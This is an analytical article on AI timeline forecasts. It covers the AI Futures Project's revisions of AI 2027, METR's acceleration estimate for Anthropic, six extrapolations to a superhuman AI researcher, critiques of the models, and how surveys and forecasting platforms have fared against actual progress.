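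一色 instead attributed the later dates to the new model's allowance for power shortages, slow data centre construction and limited chip supply. These constraints and the uneven performance that Malcolm Murray stressed may be good reasons for a later forecast, but they weren't the main reason the forecasters gave.

Evidence about AI in practice played some part in Lifland's personal forecast. In July 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the original model and "downlift", presumably METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers. He moved it again in November, to 2035, after early results from the new model.

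In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By a rough calculation, the shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower requirement. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 27 minutes, which is 13.7 doublings short of three work-years. Cutting the doubling time by a month and a half therefore brings the date forward by about 21 months. Cutting the requirement to one work-year saves 1.6 doublings, or about 9 months at the old pace. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than the two combined, probably because he expects later doublings to be quicker.

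In a smaller revision in August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the automated coder from mid-2028 to November 2027. The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods had given him similar dates, which made him more confident. Such agreement is weaker evidence when one person chooses the inputs for all three methods. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but accept that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

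Lifland and Halstead further adjusted the model's results by hand. Lifland moved his date later to allow for model errors and data shortages, since the model in effect assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%. He also suspected that unreliability or misalignment might hold back automation even when AI was technically capable of it. Such judgements produced very different ranges. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland's forecast did not reach 90% until October 2070.

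### Grading *AI 2027* against events

The forecasters also use *AI 2027* itself to estimate dates. They compare its dated predictions with what happened, then adjust the remaining dates to match the actual pace of progress. They estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places at the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication, would take 32 months and happen at the end of 2027. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved their estimate for the start of the takeoff to mid-2028.

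By August, Lifland and colleagues had estimated the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would mean the automated coder arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

The percentages depend a lot on how the predictions are averaged. In the first grading, 7 of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. The forecasters preferred the category averages so that computing power would not dominate the result.

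A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction rather than what AI could do in the real world. By the forecasters' own estimate at the time, uplift was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted. A reply from the scenario's side pointed out that revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. In August the forecasters also explained the low uplift figure by saying they now thought AI had been helping less at the scenario's starting point than they had assumed in 2025. They acknowledge that this still means reality was behind schedule.

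Some of the scenario's descriptions held up well. It called early 2026 "Coding Automation", and coding agents did become very popular then. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together in one national effort in mid-2026, which the forecasters count as a miss. They also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead in 2025 was closer to zero to two months.

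### Where the factor of 1.7 comes from

The November revision began with an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, which the forecasters inferred from METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace had doubled and that AI's share of the speedup was 80%. The earlier calculation, 2^0.8, which the table also uses, assumes that the causes multiply. If they add, AI contributes 80% of the extra pace, which gives 1.8. The choice of formula matters much less than METR's two estimates.

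| Overall acceleration | AI's part if its share is 80% | AI's part if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (bottom of METR's range) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (Ord's estimate) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 (METR's best guess) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 (top of METR's range) | 2.4 | 1.7 |

*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's test scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the acceleration ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9.

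The factor applies to all of an AI company's progress, so individual researchers would have to speed up by much more. With the hypothetical shares from the earlier example of a twelvefold uplift, research would have to be 2.4 times as fast and researchers nearly 6 times as productive.

To compare this with *AI 2027*, the forecasters reproduced the scenario's general course in their model. In that run, the AI-attributable factor reached 1.7 in about April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implies for Anthropic. By this measure, actual progress was ahead of the scenario, although earlier in the year the forecasters had put uplift at 17% of its predicted level. Uplift may have grown extraordinarily fast between the two estimates, or they may disagree because one came mostly from public evidence and the other from inside Anthropic.

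### Six ways to a date in 2027 or 2028

Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's report with several new estimates of when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that fit a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste continues to improve at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point continues to rise | July or December 2027 |
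| Anthropic's automation of research tasks continues | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | Sometime in 2027 |
| Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff continues to grow | Mid-2028 |

The extrapolation of research taste estimates when AI will match the best human researchers in taste, assuming that AI's taste keeps improving at the recent, faster pace without accelerating further. Because this leaves out any extra help from better AI, the forecasters think the estimated date is more likely to be too late than too early. But it will be too early if part of the recent pace was a one-off gain from an unusually large training run, as Toby Ord argues.

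Two of the other methods use Anthropic's accounts of its work. Extrapolating exponentially from the uplift that staff report gives the latest date, mid-2028, even though the forecasters suspect that staff overestimate how much AI helps them. Extrapolating from the share of research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. Both methods ignore the possibility that automation itself will speed up progress.

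The method based on ECI points allows the effect of each point on uplift to grow. If one more point used to raise uplift by 5% and now raises it by 15%, the method projects an even larger increase from the next points. It gives a date of December 2027 using the staff's reports, or July if all of the meaningful speed-up from AI has come in the past year. Davidson's model puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if better software can produce runaway progress without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

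The earliest date comes from filtering runs of the AI Futures Model. The forecasters run the model many times with different inputs and keep only the runs that produce a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. Half of those runs reach a SAR by February 2027. The dates get later when the forecasters also require a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, because most runs that reach 1.7 in November grow more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

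In the typical surviving run, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median human researcher, a claim that others can test. Halstead cites preliminary results from a company called P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts, though the research tasks had checkable answers. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. If current models are well below the median researcher at choosing what to study, February 2027 is too early.

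Nearly all of these six methods depend on Anthropic's data, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, or METR misread it, most of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

The forecasters who developed these methods also revised their dates by very different amounts. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder, an easier milestone than a SAR, was January 2030. By November he thought a SAR was likely in 2027, a shift of at least two years in under three months. Kokotajlo, who had given even odds of a SAR before 2029, moved much less. *AI 2027*, previously its authors' fast case, is now close to their central forecast.

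### Criticism of the models

A pseudonymous critic published a long attack on the original *AI 2027* model in mid-2025. Part of it concerned the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, which can make the forecast depend surprisingly little on how good AI is today. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. An AI with a one-hour horizon would then reach a horizon of one work-year in 27 months, while an AI with a one-second horizon, 3,600 times shorter, would need only 36 months.

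The forecasters replied that the criticism did not overturn their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also challenged others to produce a better model. Lifland later added that the resulting changes might move his median significantly, and in July he made it two years later. The critic's objection applies less to the uplift method, where a less capable AI today does delay the date substantially, as the first table in this section shows.

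Naam also applies his criticism of time horizons to *AI 2027*. The November dates avoid some of this criticism because they depend less on time horizons than earlier ones did. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published it in enough detail, while the new forecasts rely almost entirely on Anthropic's data. Until one side has data from the other's companies, both could be right about the companies they cover.

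Filtering the model also raises a problem of its own. Kokotajlo's August model had given such a high factor a chance of less than 4%, so the result might mean that the world is in an unlikely corner of the model, as the filter assumes. It might also mean that the model is wrong, or that METR's estimate is. Suppose someone was 90% sure of the model, and thought that an estimate of 1.7 had a 20% chance of turning up if the model or the estimate was faulty. After the report, their confidence in the model should fall to

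(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 64%

The 90% and 20% are invented, but a result this surprising under a model should lower anyone's trust in that model. The forecasters adjusted the inputs and parts of the structure to find what had gone wrong, but say they could not reach strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They accept that there may be modelling errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the overall picture. The simple extrapolations support this view to some extent, since they don't need the full model and still mostly give 2027.

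The forecasts for TED-AI have weaker support because the extrapolations stop at the SAR. If the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 is 75%, a forecast of 35% to 65% for TED-AI by the same date implies a 47% to 87% chance that TED-AI arrives by then, given that a SAR does. Someone who accepts the forecasts for automated research but gives TED-AI only a 20% chance of following that quickly would put the chance of TED-AI by that date at 15%.

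Tadepalli disputes this step because the model treats TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research and doesn't account for any lack of data from other kinds of work. In August Lifland accepted that a proper treatment of data would probably lengthen timelines a bit. But he and Halstead think the model's takeoff is otherwise too slow. To allow for faster chip production, Halstead randomly limited the time from automated coder to TED-AI in each simulation to two, five or ten years, or set no limit. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case the model leaves out research steps that have to happen in sequence.

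Tadepalli's last criticism is that people's reactions are "suspiciously asymmetric", meaning that they respond much more strongly to evidence for early dates. He mentions people who wrote that METR's report made them feel physically ill. This criticism is only partly fair to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, from 2027 to December 2030, and he and his co-authors reminded readers in April that they had promised to update in both directions.

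Kokotajlo's dates moved later four times in a row and then earlier three times in a row, which suggests that he reacted too slowly to each change of pace. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. Some of the drift in 2025 was natural, since every year without AGI rules out the earliest dates. But if the chance of AGI arriving were the same each year, this would explain only about one year of a drift of three or more. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the response to METR's report, which he thinks people should have anticipated months earlier from what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. He also worries that some people are now overreacting. Still, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

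## Surveys, forecasting platforms and their record

The AI Futures Project's dates reflect the judgement of a few people who work together, while surveys and forecasting platforms gather the views of hundreds or thousands. Most of these groups expect human-level AI later than Kokotajlo and his colleagues do, but their median dates range from 2028 to 2098.

### The main panels

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies. It collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. They concern high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided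 machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

Researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the first survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions had hardly changed since 2016, so new wording can't explain much of the shift up to 2023.

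The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel that includes 339 AI experts and a group of superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on mostly geopolitical questions (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

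The institute asked how likely most panelists were to agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year they would agree if they did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. Assuming it happens, the median expert forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but their forecast year was 2047.

These years leave out the one-in-five chance that it doesn't happen this century. If we treat the expert medians as one person's view, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. Agreement that AGI has arrived might also come years after the technology does. A footnote in the institute's post gives a different standard, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so panelists may not all have had the same system in mind.

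Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from volunteers. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system that can control a robot, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it as a machine. A separate question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, sets an easier standard.

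The forecast date for general AI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later, according to 80,000 Hours (2026). By mid-March 2026, the date on Metaculus was September 2032. For weakly general AI, a forecast from December 2024 gave December 2026, and the date on Metaculus in spring 2026 was April 2028.

Forecasters put general AI six and a half years away both at the start of 2025 and in March 2026, and weakly general AI two years away both times. They would produce this pattern if they thought AGI equally likely to arrive in every month and learned nothing, on balance, from a year of news. They did react to news, but their shifts toward later and earlier dates nearly cancelled out.

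### Questions about superintelligence itself

Few surveys ask about superintelligence directly. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) asks how long superintelligence would take to follow weakly general AI. In July 2025, the median forecast was 30 months. Forecasters gave a 25% chance of less than 8 months and a 25% chance of more than 10 years, including a 12% chance of more than 50 years. By October, the median had risen to 32.6 months.

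Adding 32.6 months to April 2028 puts superintelligence at the end of 2030. The true median is probably later, because long delays at either stage stretch the total, as in the earlier two-stage example. The end of 2030 is nearly two years before Metaculus' own date for general AI. Both dates could be right, since a superintelligence could lack the robot skills that the general AI question requires. But the dates may also differ because different people answered the two questions. Only 332 people had answered the one about the gap, compared with about 1,800 for general AI.

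In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about superintelligence, defined as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of fields. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, or roughly 2032 to 2036, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years. About 6% said it already existed, which suggests that some respondents read the definition loosely. With only 103 respondents, the margin of error on the 20.6% is about eight percentage points, even if the sample was random.

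Agreement about AGI could be hard to reach. In the same survey, about 22% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough.

*Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports medians of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but the pilot's question was about a tripling across the whole field.

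### Why the answers differ by decades

| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Spring 2026 | AI passes the easier set of tests | April 2028 |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | AI passes the harder set, including robotics | September 2032 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
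| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Stricter definitions generally go with later dates, but they don't explain all the differences between forecasts. AI Impacts' standard covers physical as well as mental tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is easier to meet in both respects, and its experts answered more than a year later, after a good deal of progress. Yet their date is eight years later than the AI Impacts date.

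The wording of a question can matter more than its logical content. As *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* explains, the survey asks some researchers about tasks and others about occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the forecast date for all occupations is 56 years later than the date for all tasks. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and about 105 in 2022.

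*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, attributes the later date for full automation to the need for economic deployment as well as ability. But the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, so this explanation works only if many respondents ignored the wording. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers expect machines that do everything better, including AI research, to leave the world fairly normal for two generations. A more likely explanation is that people think of obstacles when they picture a whole job that they miss when they picture a list of tasks.

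The analyst's choices also affect the result. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analyst fits a curve to each set and combines the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) pools the task and occupation answers and finds a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 2023 survey put the chance at 50% by 2047 on the task question alone.

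Survey results also depend on who takes part. AI Impacts' organisers think their sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. Company staff see unreleased models, but they also have financial and social reasons to believe in rapid progress. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecaster and concludes that none is especially reliable.

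### How the forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Company leaders had expected progress to be a little faster than it was. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

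The table combines some of his examples with results from Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld score, end of 2025 | Median of a survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
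| Score on hard programming problems, 2026 | Median expert | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's yearly revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI Impacts' researchers | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Mathematicians have not yet fully validated the result in the last row. Todd had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had already solved three between them. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

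These misses are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older, slower one. Anyone who did this would have predicted too little progress on almost every question. Several of the misses in the table might therefore come from a single mistake about the trend.

An earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, suggests that the mistake wasn't limited to this period. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks, superforecasters most of all. Across all subjects, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion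 Tournament*. General forecasting skill evidently didn't keep them from underestimating AI progress.

### From benchmarks to superintelligence

The panel's late date might partly reflect its forecasts of slow growth in time horizons. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 8 hours by 2030, which implies a doubling every 18 to 23 months, far slower than even METR's older seven-month trend. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, which implies a doubling every 8 to 13 months. Experts expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR's update in May already put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, somewhat below the figure Naam gives.

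If the experts' AGI date depends only on the pace of progress, and they underestimate that pace by a factor of three, the 24 years between 2026 and 2050 shrink to eight, which gives 2034. But some experts may expect AI to do very well on software tasks and still fail for decades at the last few occupations in the definition. Correcting their benchmark forecasts would barely change their date. How many experts reason in each way can't be determined from the panel's published medians.

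Forecasters' skill over long periods is also largely untested. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. A forecast of superintelligence in 2034 looks nearly ten times further ahead than 300 days. AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers don't yet know how much of this ability carries over to less conventional ones. Relying on AI forecasts therefore wouldn't avoid the problem.

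A record on benchmarks is therefore better evidence about the early milestones, which depend on skills close to those the benchmarks measure. It is a good reason to distrust a forecaster who puts the automated coder far in the future because they expect slow progress. It is much weaker evidence about how long AI will take to learn the rest of the economy's jobs.

### Forecasts of everyday usefulness

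80,000 Hours quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Several prominent forecasts of usefulness were too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a site that grades well-known predictions, counts four misses among the five it has settled. One of the misses is OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so they aren't a representative sample, and it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss.

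*2025 in AI predictions* includes Anthropic's 2025 forecast that in late 2026 or early 2027, AI would be able to navigate every interface available to a person doing digital work. In late November 2026, agents still failed more than half of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0.

Forecasts of how much people would use and pay for AI were too low. At the start of 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, a group of forecasters who were fairly optimistic about AI expected the leading companies' yearly revenue to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached about $30 billion. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that forecasters had been about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would earn only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

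Both kinds of error make sense if AI became valuable as a tool before it could work reliably alone. A programmer may pay a lot for an agent that needs constant checking, but such an agent can't replace a clerk. The overestimates were mostly about unsupervised work, though forecasters were too pessimistic about OSWorld's short tasks. According to Todd, forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

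### The split of November 2026

All of these panel answers predate METR's report on Anthropic, so we can't tell from them whether the wider group of experts has changed its mind. The public reaction came from individuals. On 19 November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The headline matches Ryan Greenblatt's words about his own forecast. Lifland and his co-authors were among those who changed their forecasts, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, using a somewhat different definition, had implied a chance of only about 20% by 2039.

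Three days later Tadepalli published his case against expecting superintelligence in 2027. He treats the TED-AI forecast as a forecast of superintelligence. Superintelligence is a higher bar than TED-AI, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

People who moved their forecasts to 2027 can point out that most forecasters have underestimated AI since at least 2022. Those who didn't can reply that this record covers benchmarks, revenue and use, not the step from automated research to every other kind of expertise. They can also point to earlier swings of opinion. Forecasts had moved later for a year and were moving earlier again in February 2026, when 80,000 Hours thought both swings had probably gone too far.
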